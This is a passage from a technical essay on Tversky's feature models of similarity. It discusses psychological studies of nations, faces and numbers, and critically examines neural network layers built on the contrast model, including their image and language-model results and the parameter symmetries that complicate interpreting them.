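Suppose we add a mouse, which has only fur, to the robin and the bat. The robin, bat and mouse have saliences of 4, 3 and 1, so we can set M to 4 and give the bat a private feature of weight 1 and the mouse one of weight 3.

| Pair | Shared features | Distinctive features, with private ones | 4 minus half of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat | 2 | 4 | 2 |
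| Robin and mouse | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Bat and mouse | 1 | 6 | 1 |

To go the other way, from distinctive to common features, we add for each object a feature that all the other objects share, such as "anything but a robin". Its weight is half the robin's salience. This weight is not added to the similarity of any pair that includes the robin, which reproduces the penalty for the robin's salience, again up to a constant.

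Shmuel Sattath and Tversky published the general result in *On the relation between common and distinctive feature models* (1987). Corter and Tversky, working from the manuscript, state that if an additive measure on one set of features fits the dissimilarities under the distinctive-features model, then another additive measure, on a different set of features, fits them under the common-features model up to a constant. The converse also holds. The two measures have the same number of free parameters but assign weight to different features. Corter and Tversky concluded that goodness of fit can't be used to choose between the models, and that the choice depends on how easy the clusters are to interpret and how useful the resulting diagram is.

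The result doesn't cover each object's similarity to itself. In the common-features account above, the robin scores 4 with itself, the bat 3 and the mouse 1. In the distinctive-features account, all three score 4, since nothing differs from itself. People are seldom asked to rate an object against itself, but a researcher can easily compute these similarities for a network. If the dot products of the network's representations with themselves are unequal, a purely distinctive account can't fit the full table. Cosine similarity removes this evidence, because every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself.

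Navarro raises two further objections, one psychological and one statistical. If an igloo is "dome-shaped" and "made of ice", its complementary feature is something like "not dome-shaped and not made of ice". The equivalence requires people to evaluate this feature by a different rule from the one they use for the simple features that make it up, and Navarro sees no compelling reason to think they do. The statistical objection is that two models with the same number of parameters and the same fit to one table may differ in how many other tables they could fit, so it might still be possible to choose between them by measuring their complexity.

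The psychological objection is strongest when objects change. If we add glasses to two faces and their similarity rises, the common-features model attributes the rise to the glasses they now share. The distinctive-features version has to shrink both faces' private features when the glasses are added. That seems contrived, but Seitz's *Relative attention across features predicts that common features increase geometric similarity* describes a mechanism with a comparable effect. If people divide a fixed amount of attention among all features, a new shared feature draws attention away from the differences. With equal attention to each feature, two faces that differ on two of four features have a distance of 2/4, which falls to 2/5 when both receive glasses. A rise in similarity after adding a shared feature therefore does not prove that shared features enter the score directly.

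### Sixteen nations

Navarro and Lee tested all four models on similarity judgements of 16 nations. They thought that asking people directly how similar two countries are would prompt the question "compared to what?", so they showed 16 students lists of four countries and asked them to choose the most similar pair in each. Together the students judged all 1,820 possible lists, with most judging 91 each. Every pair of countries appeared in 91 lists, and its similarity was the proportion of those lists in which students chose it, with a small statistical correction. Italy and Spain scored 0.90, and Germany and Cuba scored 0.04.

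To avoid rewarding long lists of features, the researchers minimised the Geometric Complexity Criterion (GCC), which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt had developed in 2000:

GCC = Σ(s − ŝ)²/2σ² + ((m + 1)/2) ln(n(n − 1)/4πσ²) + ½ ln det G

The sum runs over all pairs of objects, where s is the observed similarity and ŝ is the fitted one. The noise in the data is σ, the number of objects is n, and the number of features is m. A given misfit counts less when the data are noisier. The matrix G depends on which objects have which features and on the model's rule for combining them. Its determinant is larger when changes in the weights can produce a wider range of similarity tables. A lower GCC is better.

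| Model | Features | Variance explained | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | 7 | 78.1% | 41.2 |
| Distinctive features | 5 | 71.0% | 41.5 |
| Weighted mixture, ρ = 0.7 | 6 | 80.8% | 36.9 |
| Modified contrast model | 7 | 81.2% | 41.0 |

The mixture has a somewhat lower GCC and the other three are nearly tied, yet their features differ. The common-features model grouped western European, Caribbean, southern African and Asian countries, as well as five "world powers". It also paired Iraq with Libya and Indonesia with the Philippines. The distinctive-features model divided developed from developing countries, Asia from the rest, and Africa and the Middle East from the rest. Its other two divisions have no obvious meaning, but Italy, Germany and Spain are the only countries on the same listed side of both. The model can't include western Europe as a shared feature, so it seems to have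 approximated that feature with these two divisions.

The modified model found six common features, including western Europe and the world powers, and one distinctive feature, developed versus developing. Navarro and Lee argue that the distinctive feature makes sense only as a distinction, because two developed countries needn't be alike, but a developed and a developing country differ. The mixture model left this division out, although it was the most prominent regularity in the data. With ρ = 0.7, including it would have made developed countries much more similar to each other than developing countries are to each other.

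This is a good argument against the mixture, but we can't establish from the similarities alone that the feature is a distinction. Two shared features, "developed" and "developing", would give the same scores with a lower baseline. We need a meaningful baseline to say that agreement adds nothing and difference subtracts something, and the task doesn't provide one. Students chose exactly one of the six pairs in every list, so the average similarity of all pairs had to be about 0.17 whatever they thought of the countries.

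Navarro also asked 14 other students to choose the most different pair in each list. From these data, every model except the common-features model yielded one feature, developed versus developing, which explained 28.4 per cent of the variance. The common-features model yielded no features that justified the added complexity. This is consistent with Navarro and Lee's interpretation, but the common-features model is also at a disadvantage here because it needs two features to express a contrast that the other models express with one.

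### What simplicity can decide

Simplicity can still help to choose between exactly equivalent accounts, because the equivalent account under another model often needs extra features. Navarro and Lee tested this in 2001 with artificial similarities for seven objects and four features. They generated data with only shared features, only distinctive features or an even balance, added noise, and ran their fitting method ten times on each. The GCC was lowest at the correct value of ρ in all three cases, and the method recovered the correct features in 25 of 30 runs. But they gave the method the true amount of noise, and one of the models it could choose had produced the data. With real judgements, the amount of noise may be unknown and all the available models may be wrong.

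In a separate simulation, Navarro and Lee fitted the mixture with different values of ρ to five sets of artificial similarities, each based on five features. When a different model had generated the data, models that gave more weight to shared features fitted better than models that gave more weight to distinctive ones. Navarro later compared the complexity of the four models on 100 random sets of features. The common-features model was the most complex and the distinctive-features model the simplest. The other two fell in between, and the modified model was always more complex than the mixture. A higher percentage of explained variance may therefore reflect only a model's greater flexibility.

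Simplicity did rule out the common-features model in a study of ten cartoon faces that varied in hairstyle, hair colour, and the shape and colour of their glasses. Ten students rated the similarity of every pair. With three features each, the common-features model explained 63.9 per cent of the variance with a GCC of 23.3, while the distinctive-features model explained 82.1 per cent with a GCC of 18.1. The faces divided by gender and by the shape of their glasses, and the common-features model would have needed four features to describe these two divisions. But the modified model, with a GCC of 18.4, was practically tied with the distinctive-features model, so the data gave no basis for choosing between them. Both used the same two divisions, but the third feature was the colour of the glasses in one and a group of "ordinary" faces in the other.

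For the kinship terms, simplicity and interpretability favoured different models. The mixture and distinctive-features models had the lowest GCC values, at about 50, compared with 56.1 for the modified model and 59.6 for the common-features model. Navarro still judged the modified model arguably the best, because it represented gender as one distinction and siblings, parents and grandparents as shared features. Navarro regards the GCC as an aid to scientific judgement and was willing to accept a worse value for more meaningful features.

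Judging accounts by how interpretable their features are has a weakness too, because people are good at finding names for groups. Navarro and Lee suggest that Iraq and Libya go together as Arab countries or as "rogue states". The modified model also put Cuba in the group, which favours the political label, but adding or removing Cuba barely changed the GCC. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity. If so, recognising a feature isn't independent evidence about the similarity judgements it is supposed to explain. Navarro and Lee count unnameable features against an account because they want regularities that people could attend to. The case for interpretability is even weaker for neural networks, which may well use properties that people have no name for.

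Better evidence comes from features that reappear under different models. In a 1975 study, people rated how similar the numbers 0 to 9 are as abstract concepts. Navarro and Lee, in *Combining Dimensions and Features in Similarity-Based Representations*, report that eight shared features explain 90.9 per cent of the variance in these ratings, and that a single dimension with four shared features explains 90.0 per cent. Corter and Tversky's tree, which uses distinctive features, also explains 90 per cent. All three models put 2, 4 and 8 in one group and 3, 6 and 9 in another, so these groups don't seem to depend on the choice of model. All three also represent the size of the numbers, two as overlapping groups of neighbouring numbers and the other as a continuous dimension. The fits are too close to favour either description of size.

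## Tversky neural networks

Navarro and Lee searched for features after collecting the similarities. A network can instead learn its features while it learns to compute the similarities. Doumbouya and colleagues designed layers that do this, using a version of Tversky's contrast model that fits the usual way of training networks. They released the work in June 2025 and presented a revised version at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Several results, including the most striking, changed between the two versions.

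Others had already brought Tversky's formulas into machine learning. *Learning Tversky Similarity* (2020) proposed a way to learn his ratio model, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1, from training data. Salehi, Erdogmus and Gholipour had used Tversky's formula as a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) for a network that outlines regions in three-dimensional images. In June 2025, Doumbouya and colleagues wrote that deep learning had not used Tversky's model before. Their abstract for ICLR makes the narrower and more accurate claim that nobody had made it a general-purpose building block.

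### An object as a vector and a set

Tversky's features are either in a set or not, whereas training by gradient descent needs to know how the output responds to tiny changes in the parameters. The solution is to treat each object as a vector and a set at once. The layer has a feature bank Ω, a list of learned vectors f₁, f₂, …, f_n with as many entries as the objects' own vectors. The amount of feature k in object a is the dot product a_k = a · f_k, and the object has the feature if this amount is positive:

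A = {f_k in Ω : a · f_k > 0}

The salience of the object is the sum of its positive amounts:

f(A) = Σ a_k, over all k with a_k > 0

Here f without a subscript is Tversky's measure, and f_k is a vector in the bank. To measure the shared features, the layer combines the two objects' amounts of each one:

f(A∩B) = Σ Ψ(a_k, b_k), over all k with a_k > 0 and b_k > 0

Researchers choose the function Ψ before training. Suppose the bank has three features, with amounts (3, 2, −1) for object a and (2, −1, 1) for object b. Both objects have feature 1, only a has feature 2, and only b has feature 3.

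| Choice of Ψ | Contribution of a shared feature | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Product | a_k b_k | 6 |
| Minimum | the smaller amount | 2 |
| Maximum | the larger amount | 3 |
| Mean | (a_k + b_k)/2 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean | √(a_k b_k) | 2.45 |

A sixth option, softmin, is a smooth approximation of the minimum.

There are two ways to measure distinctive features. The first, "ignorematch", counts only features that the other object lacks:

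f(A−B) = Σ a_k, over all k with a_k > 0 and b_k ≤ 0

In the example, this gives 2 for a and 1 for b. The second, "substractmatch" (the paper's spelling), penalises differences in amount by counting the excess a_k − b_k as distinctive of a when both objects have a feature but a has more of it. Feature 1 then adds 3 − 2 = 1 to what is distinctive of a.

The Tversky similarity layer puts these measures into the contrast model, S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A), and training adjusts θ, α and β along with the feature bank. If the layer uses the product for shared features and ignorematch for distinctive ones, with θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, the example scores 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5. Replacing the product with the minimum lowers the score to 0.5.

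The Tversky projection layer compares an input with each of its learned prototypes and returns a score for each. It can replace a linear layer, which returns the dot product of the input with each of its weight vectors. With p prototypes, n features and vectors of d entries, the Tversky layer has d(p + n) + 3 parameters, while the linear layer has dp, plus p if it includes a constant for each class. Several Tversky layers in one network can share a feature bank.

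This construction departs from Tversky's theory partly because an object's shared and distinctive parts may not add up to its salience. In the example, the salience of a is 3 + 2 = 5. An additive measure would make its shared and distinctive parts add up to 5, but the product and ignorematch give 6 and 2. For a feature that both objects have, the parts add up to a_k only if the minimum, as the shared part, is combined with substractmatch, which counts any excess as distinctive. The other combinations keep the form of the contrast model but don't use a single additive measure.

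The cut at zero also means that a trace of a feature can change the score a lot. Suppose b has feature k and the amount of it in a rises from zero to slightly above zero. Under ignorematch, the feature stops being distinctive of b, so the penalty βb_k disappears. With the product, the new shared contribution θa_k b_k is still almost zero. The score therefore jumps by about βb_k, and gradient descent has no slope to follow at the jump.

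### Solving XOR with two features

Doumbouya and colleagues emphasise that one Tversky projection layer can compute XOR, a function of two binary digits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear layer can't do this. Let D(x) be the score of class 1 minus the score of class 0. For any linear layer, D(0,0) + D(1,1) = D(0,1) + D(1,0), but XOR requires the left side to be negative and the right side to be positive.

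A Tversky layer fails in the same way unless at least one of its features depends on both digits. If each feature depends on only one digit, the score is a term for the first digit plus a term for the second, and the same equation holds.

The paper proves that a solution exists by constructing one with two features and two prototypes. One set of values that works is f₁ = (1, −2) and f₂ = (−2, 1), with the prototype p = (−1, −1) for class 1 and q = (1, 1) for class 0. The dot product of p with each feature vector is 1, so p has both features. For q, both dot products are −1, so it has neither. We use the product and ignorematch, with θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5.

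| Input x | x · f₁ | x · f₂ | Features of x | S(x,p) | S(x,q) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | none | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −2 | 1 | f₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | −2 | f₁ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (1,1) | −1 | −1 | none | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The input (0,1) shares f₂ with p, which adds 1, and lacks f₁, which subtracts 0.5. It shares nothing with q, and its feature f₂ subtracts 0.5 from that comparison. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) have no features, so they match q perfectly and lose 1 against p. A prototype in this layer is similar to its class only in terms of the features in the bank. In ordinary space, p is closer to (0,0) than to either of the inputs it represents.

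This extra power comes from the cut at zero. If we hold the prototype p fixed and write p_k for its amount of feature k, the score with the product and ignorematch is

S(a,p) = θ Σ p_k max(a_k, 0) − α Σ max(a_k, 0) − β Σ p_k [a_k ≤ 0]

The first and last sums run over the features that p has, and the middle one over those it lacks. The square bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The function max(a_k, 0) is the ReLU, the standard nonlinear step in neural networks, so each feature works much like a hidden unit in an ordinary two-layer network, which can also compute XOR. The XOR result shows that a Tversky layer can do more than a single linear layer, but it isn't evidence for Tversky's theory of similarity in particular.

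A second hand-built layer in the paper adds two binary digits. Its inputs include a third number that is 1 only when both digits are 1, so the layer is given the result of the hard part of the addition.

Gradient descent often fails to find a solution even when one exists. Doumbouya and colleagues trained small Tversky layers on XOR under many settings, with 1,000 passes over the data in each run. The text of the June 2025 version reports 12,960 runs, but its tables add up to 11,664. About 30 per cent of the runs learned the function. The product with substractmatch did best, at 53 per cent. The minimum with substractmatch, the only combination that is additive for features both objects have, succeeded in 2 per cent of its 972 runs, and the geometric mean never succeeded. The success rate was highest with 16 features, at 42 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for 32 features and 12 per cent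 for one.

### Classifying images

For larger tests, Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a Tversky layer. They trained the original and modified versions with the same settings on MNIST (handwritten digits) and NABirds (photographs of North American birds). On NABirds, the Tversky layer had 224 features.

The main result in June 2025 came from freezing the backbone, which is everything before the last layer. The backbone kept the weights it had learned from another image collection, ImageNet, and training changed only the new last layer. On NABirds, the Tversky version classified 44.9 per cent of the photographs correctly and the linear version 36.0 per cent, which the paper describes as a relative improvement of 24.7 per cent. On MNIST, the relative improvement was 8.5 per cent. When training could also change the backbone,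 the two versions were almost equally accurate on NABirds, at 83.7 per cent for the Tversky version and 83.6 per cent for the linear one.

The revised abstract by Doumbouya and colleagues no longer mentions the frozen backbone. It reports that the Tversky version gains 2.36 percentage points on NABirds when the whole network starts from random weights. Their conference poster gives accuracies of 65.20 ± 0.26 per cent for the Tversky version and 62.84 ± 0.45 per cent for the baseline, so the gap is several times the variation. On MNIST, the corresponding figures are 99.56 ± 0.06 and 99.54 ± 0.04 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation. A secondary summary of the conference paper puts the frozen-backbone result at 38.73 for the Tversky layer and 40.25 for the linear one, apparently on NABirds. If that is right, the largest improvement in the first version has become a small loss.

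The gain from random weights is better supported, since the June 2025 version gave no error margins for ResNet-50. But the Tversky network also has more parameters, as Doumbouya and colleagues acknowledge, because it has a feature bank as well as prototypes. It also has an extra nonlinear step. A fairer comparison would be with a two-layer head with 224 hidden units. If that head did as well, the gain would come from the added capacity rather than from the use of shared and distinctive features.

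### Predicting words

The other large test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. It measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the words that come next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

GPT-2's output layer compares a vector for the text so far with a vector, called a prototype, for each token (a word or part of a word). Tying the prototypes means using the same token vectors at the input and the output, which is standard for GPT-2. Doumbouya and colleagues tested tied and untied prototypes, starting either from OpenAI's released weights (fine-tuning) or from random weights (training from scratch). One Tversky variant replaced only the output layer, while others also replaced layers inside the model.

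The table below gives the linear result first and the Tversky result second. The ICLR figures come from the secondary summary, which matches the poster on the figures that appear in both.

| Condition | June 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, tied | 136.04 → 125.86 | 112.81 → 103.99 |
| From scratch, untied | 134.06 → 117.59 | 111.79 → 98.22 |
| Fine-tuned, untied | 34.85 → 32.31 | 30.52 → 28.33 |
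| Fine-tuned, tied | 19.99 → 20.46 | 18.31 → 18.62 |

The perplexities fell for both kinds of model between the two versions, but the relative differences barely changed. The Tversky models did better in three conditions and worse in the fourth, in which fine-tuning started from tied weights. Doumbouya and colleagues point out that the Tversky parameters in that condition started from random values, while the ordinary model could use everything it had already learned, which plausibly explains the result. But that condition also had by far the lowest perplexity, so the best model in the experiment was an ordinary GPT-2.

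The claim that Tversky layers cut the number of parameters by 34.8 per cent also comes from the tied model trained from scratch. The published counts show that the saving is due to replacing the feed-forward networks in GPT-2's 12 blocks, which have 4,722,432 parameters each. Suppose 768 prototypes of 768 numbers take the place of each network, and we add one shared bank of 8,192 features and values of θ, α and β for 13 layers. The total then falls from 124,439,808 to 81,140,007, exactly the number in the paper. The same calculation gives the exact size of the untied model.

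The smaller model has no feed-forward networks, which hold nearly half of GPT-2's parameters. Removing them could itself help on a small text collection, because a large model can memorise the training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The June 2025 experiments include no ordinary model of the same reduced size, so we can't separate the effect of Tversky similarity from the effect of a smaller network.

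The results for replacing only the output layer suggest that the distinction matters. When the models kept their feed-forward networks and were trained from scratch, the best tied Tversky model had a perplexity of 145.5, worse than the ordinary model's 136.0. The best untied one was about equal to the ordinary model, at 133.5 against 134.1. A Tversky output layer alone gave its clearest gain in the fine-tuned, untied condition. There the feature bank added 12.6 million parameters, and perplexity depended heavily on the bank's size. With 256 features, perplexity was never below 114, and it took 4,096 to match the linear layer.

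Doumbouya and colleagues also chose their results in a way that favours the Tversky models. In each condition, they tried well over a hundred combinations of architecture, bank size and formula, and compared the lowest validation perplexity with that of a single ordinary model. The lowest of so many scores is partly due to luck. Using a separate test set, or searching equally long over ordinary models, would give a fairer comparison.

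Other programmers have begun to build on the design. Verskyt, a Python library, implements the layers and tools for inspecting them, which makes replication easier. Blackroot, in *Tversky All Test 100MIsh*, released a language model inspired by the version with Tversky layers throughout, and reported that the layers ran about as fast as equivalent linear ones. But the trial was informal, under the heading "Vibe Check", and the model's design departs from the original in major ways. The trial shows that such a model can be trained, but provides little evidence about whether Tversky similarity improves it.

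### Looking at prototypes and features

Doumbouya and colleagues argue for these layers on accuracy and also present them as easier to interpret, because a score consists of terms for shared and distinctive features. The layer adds up these terms to compute the score, unlike the terms of an explanation that a researcher fits afterwards. Whether they help a reader interpret the layer depends on what the features are.

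A learned prototype is normally a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. To make prototypes visible, Doumbouya and colleagues stored each one as an image. The network processes this image as it would a photograph, up to the layer before the comparison, and uses the resulting vector as the prototype. Training adjusts the image's pixels. They did the same with the features.

They applied this method to two small networks trained on MNIST. In both, the same convolutional layers turn a 28 by 28 pixel image of a digit into 36 numbers. One network then has a single Tversky layer with 10 prototypes and 20 features, and the other has three linear layers with ReLU steps between them. The Tversky network was slightly less accurate, at 98.7 per cent against 99.1. In the versions that don't store parameters as images, it had 7,023 parameters against 21,394.

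The Tversky prototypes and features show lines and curves like pen strokes, while the linear prototypes look like textures in which a digit is hard to make out. The Tversky prototype for 7 has both a serif at the upper left and a bar through the middle, though many people write a 7 without one or the other. The prototype for 9 has both an open and a closed loop. A Tversky prototype seems to combine the variants of its class instead of showing one typical example.

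But the comparison changes the depth as well as the type of layer. The image of a Tversky prototype passes only through the convolutional layers, while the image of a linear prototype also passes through two further layers, so the textures might come from the greater depth. One could test this by putting a single linear layer directly after the convolutional layers and looking at its prototypes. Also, 784 pixels produce only 36 numbers, so many different images can give the same prototype vector. The image we see therefore depends on where training started as well as on the vector the layer uses.

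The feature images can also explain a comparison. Doumbouya and colleagues show two digits along with the strokes they share and those only one of them has, which gives more information than a single score. They didn't test whether people could use such a figure, for example to predict which digits the network would confuse. They also didn't remove a stroke from a digit to see whether the score changed as the explanation implies. In the June 2025 version, they only propose an experiment of this kind, in which a network trained without barred sevens would acquire the bar through a new feature and an edit to its prototype.

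The poster by Doumbouya and colleagues extends the idea to words. The features of "like" that "love" lacks lead to words such as "akin", "resembling" and "analogous". The features of "love" that "like" lacks lead to "affection", "passion" and "marriage", but also to "hate" and "hatred". So the operation separates two senses of "like" quite well. The shared features are harder to interpret. They lead to "adore" and "loves", but also to word fragments such as "agre", "trave" and "neighb". This is only one pair of words, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

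Readability also depends on the size of the feature bank. A person can look through the digit network's 20 features in about a minute. The best fine-tuned GPT-2 with a Tversky output layer had 32,768, too many for anyone to check by eye. Even a clear feature in the last layer explains only the last step, not why the earlier layers gave a photograph a positive amount of that feature.

### Psychological plausibility

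Doumbouya and colleagues cite three observations as agreeing with Tversky. In the first, they sorted the digits of each class by salience, and the more salient ones seemed better formed. Tversky had listed good form among the sources of salience. They judged the digits' form themselves, without ratings from other people. The order may also have a simpler explanation. Under the formula, doubling an object's vector doubles its salience, so the order may partly reflect how strongly a digit activates the preceding layers, for instance because its strokes are thicker or darker.

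They also found that prototypes are more salient than individual digits. This fits Tversky's view of prototypes, but training could produce it for unrelated reasons. A single prototype has to score highly with every variant of its class, which favours prototypes with many features. If the layer uses the product, larger amounts of those features can also widen the gap between the correct class and the others, reducing the training error.

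The third observation is that α was larger than β after training, giving the input's distinctive features more weight than the prototype's. The evidence shown is a plot of θ, α and β over the training of one ResNet-50 on NABirds. Tversky had expected α > β because people focus on the subject of a comparison. In the network, however, α multiplies the distinctive features of an input A, and β those of a prototype B. If prototypes have larger amounts of their features, a smaller β can produce an equally large penalty. Comparing αf(A−B) with βf(B−A) would therefore be more informative than comparing the weights alone.

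The projection layer makes little use of asymmetry, because it always compares an input with a prototype and never the reverse. The networks learned from class labels and text, and the experiments don't compare their similarity scores with human ratings, so "psychologically plausible" applies more to the formula than to the networks' behaviour. A direct test would use pairs that people are known to judge asymmetrically, such as Tversky's countries, and check whether a trained network's scores are asymmetric in the same direction.

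The features would also be more convincing if retraining the same network produced them again. The June 2025 experiments don't test this on images or text. The XOR experiments give some reason to doubt it, since Doumbouya and colleagues show several trained layers that all compute XOR correctly with different features and prototypes. With larger feature banks, they often found clusters of similar features, which suggests that training can split the role of one feature among several.

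## Equivalent decompositions inside a Tversky layer

Trained Tversky layers with different features and prototypes can all compute XOR, and larger layers can also compute the same function with different features and prototypes. The formulas of Doumbouya and colleagues imply that several changes to a layer's parameters leave its outputs unchanged. Some of these changes also preserve the explanation a researcher would draw from the layer, while others alter how many features an input shares with a prototype, or whether shared features seem to matter more than distinctive ones. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) write that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break networks into meaningful parts, requires being able to verify that two parts of a network carry out the same computation.

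The derivations below use the layer's score for an input a and a prototype p, θf(A∩P) − αf(A−P) − βf(P−A). This score depends on the vectors only through the amounts a_k = a · f_k and p_k = p · f_k.

### Different vectors, same amounts

Take any invertible matrix M. Multiply every input and prototype by M, and every feature vector by M⁻ᵀ, the inverse of M's transpose. The amounts stay the same:

(Ma) · (M⁻ᵀf_k) = aᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀf_k = a · f_k

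For example, let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1). The input (3, 2) then has amounts 3 and 2. Let M subtract the second entry of a vector from the first. The input becomes (1, 2), and the compensating change to the features turns f₁ into (1, 1) and leaves f₂ at (0, 1). The amounts are still 3 and 2, but the cosine similarity between the two features has risen from 0 to 0.71.

An explanation in terms of amounts remains valid under this change, but a claim that two features are related because their vectors point in similar directions, or that a prototype lies close to certain inputs, does not. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove a related result for ordinary linear output layers in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If two networks produce the same scores for every input, their last representations differ only by an invertible matrix, provided that the representations span the whole space and both weight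 matrices have full rank. In a Tversky layer, applying such a matrix is only one of several changes that leave the scores the same.

A network can use this freedom only if the layers before the Tversky layer can produce Ma instead of a. A linear layer can do so by multiplying its weights and constants by M. A ReLU can't do it for most matrices, because it never produces a negative number. In the example, M turns the input (1, 2) into (−1, 2). *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two well-known operations that preserve the function of a ReLU network, which are reordering the neurons of a hidden layer and rescaling them by positive numbers. The last layer of ResNet-50 receives averages of ReLU outputs, so the preceding layers can't produce Ma for a general M. If the backbone is frozen, they can't change their output at all. Tied prototypes in GPT-2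 add another restriction, because the same vectors also serve as the model's input and the first block would have to undo the change.

If a vector perpendicular to all the features is added to a prototype, the prototype still has the same amount of each feature, so no score changes. The digit network has 20 features and vectors of 36 numbers, so a prototype can move in at least 16 independent directions in this way. This adds to the doubt about the prototype images, since the scores don't even determine the vector that an image has to produce.

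### The scale of the features

Multiplying every feature vector by a positive number c scales every amount by c, and no object gains or loses a feature. If the layer measures shared features by the product a_k p_k, their total scales by c², while the totals for distinctive features scale by c. Replacing θ with θ/c², α with α/c and β with β/c then restores every score.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a has amounts (3, 2, −1) and b has (2, −1, 1). The layer uses the product and ignorematch, which counts only features that the other object lacks.

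| | Original features | Features × 2 | Features × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| α and β | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| θ/α | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shared features add | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Distinctive features of a subtract | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinctive features of b subtract | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The same layer can therefore have a θ that is twice α or one fifth of it. Unless we fix the scale of the features, we can't tell from the ratio of θ to α whether shared or distinctive features matter more. The weighted terms, 6, 1 and 0.5, don't depend on the scale, so a researcher should compare those.

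If we use the minimum instead of the product, all three totals are multiplied by c. We then divide θ, α and β by c, which leaves their ratios unchanged. The same holds for the maximum, the mean and the geometric mean.

Rescaling only the prototypes can change which of α and β is larger. With the product and ignorematch, multiplying every prototype by t multiplies the shared total and the prototype's distinctive total by t. The input's distinctive total stays the same, because it depends on the prototype only through which features the prototype lacks. Dividing θ and β by t therefore restores the scores and leaves α unchanged. Suppose training ends with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. If we shrink every prototype to a quarter of its length and quadruple θ and β, the outputs stay the same, but β is now 1.2, twice as large as α.

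Doumbouya and colleagues used the product and ignorematch in their ResNet-50 experiments. Unless the prototypes have a fixed length, the outputs don't support the paper's psychological interpretation of α > β. Shrinking the prototypes also lowers their salience but not that of the inputs, so comparing the two saliences doesn't support it either unless the length is fixed.

### Counting shared features

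With the minimum and ignorematch, we can replace any feature vector f_k with two copies of ½f_k without changing any similarity. Each copy has half the original amount in every object. If both objects have the feature, the two copies together contribute ½min(a_k, p_k) + ½min(a_k, p_k) = min(a_k, p_k), as the original did. If only one object has it, the two halves add up to the original penalty. So if we explain a similarity by saying that an input shares five features with one prototype and two with another, those counts depend on how we have split the features.

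We can repeat this as long as the bank has room. In the example above, a and b share one feature out of three. After we split the shared feature into nine copies, they share nine out of eleven, but the score is still 0.5. Splitting preserves the total amount they share but changes the number and proportion of shared features.

The product allows fewer splits. Replacing a feature with two copies, with fractions r and s of its length, preserves the penalties only if r + s = 1 and the shared contribution only if r² + s² = 1. No two positive numbers satisfy both equations, so we can't split one feature alone. We can still split every feature into two copies of half its length and double θ, which changes the number of shared features but not their proportion.

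Training probably doesn't often produce exact copies, but someone counting features would also count each member of the clusters that Doumbouya and colleagues found in large XOR banks.

### When a penalty is also a reward

A classifier or language model usually turns the scores of its prototypes into probabilities with softmax. As Lee and Kondor note, adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. This creates an ambiguity between shared and distinctive features.

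Under ignorematch, each feature of the input is either one the prototype has or one it lacks. The input's distinctive features therefore measure f(A) minus the amounts of the features it shares with the prototype, so

−αf(A−P) = −αf(A) + α Σ a_k, over all k with a_k > 0 and p_k > 0

The term −αf(A) is the same for every prototype, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining term raises the similarity score for features that the input shares with the prototype. The algebra is the same as in the bias form of the contrast model, with the input's salience as the bias.

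Suppose α = 0.5 and an input has two features, in amounts 3 and 2. Prototype p has only the first feature and prototype q has both.

| | Penalty for what only the input has | Reward for what both have |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype p | −1 | 1.5 |
| Prototype q | 0 | 2.5 |
| q minus p | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ by the constant 2.5, which is α times the input's salience of 5. One explanation is that p scores lower because the input has a feature that p lacks, and the other is that q scores higher because it shares one more feature with the input. Both explanations give the same probabilities. Changing the input doesn't distinguish them, because the equation holds for every input. For example, if we remove the second feature, the difference between q and p falls to zero under both explanations.

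Although the layer computes the penalty and not the reward, replacing one with the other would not change any prediction. The predictions are therefore no evidence that the network "pays attention to" distinctive features, which is a further problem for the psychological reading of α. In a layer that uses the product, α also acts as a bonus for every shared feature, so each one contributes (θp_k + α)a_k in total.

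If the layer measures shared features by the mean and each class has its own constant, the ambiguity covers the whole contrast model, from counting only shared features to counting only distinctive ones. Consider two layers with the same features and prototypes, the first with θ = 2 and α = β = 0, and the second with θ = 0 and α = β = 1. The first layer's score for each class is larger by f(A) + f(P). The f(A) term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Adding f(P) to each class's constant in the second layer removes the remaining difference, and the two layers then give the same class probabilities. The published layer has no class constants, so its probabilities match exactly only if f(P) is the same for every prototype.

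Softmax also cancels the effect of features that no prototype has. Each one subtracts αa_k from every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it still raises the input's salience and appears in every list of the input's distinctive features. The digit network has 10 prototypes in 36 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such a feature. With random starting values, a given feature has only about a one in a thousand chance of being absent from all ten prototypes, though training could also remove a feature from all of them. Doumbouya and colleagues' ordering of digits by salience may therefore depend partly on features that the network doesn't use to tell the digits apart.

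These arguments don't apply to substractmatch, whose published formula counts only differences in features that both objects have. They also don't apply to the projection layer in the third-party library Verskyt, because it computes Tversky's ratio model, in which the input's salience doesn't become an added constant. Inside a network, a constant added to all of a layer's outputs usually affects later computation, unless the next step subtracts their average, as GPT-2's normalisation does.

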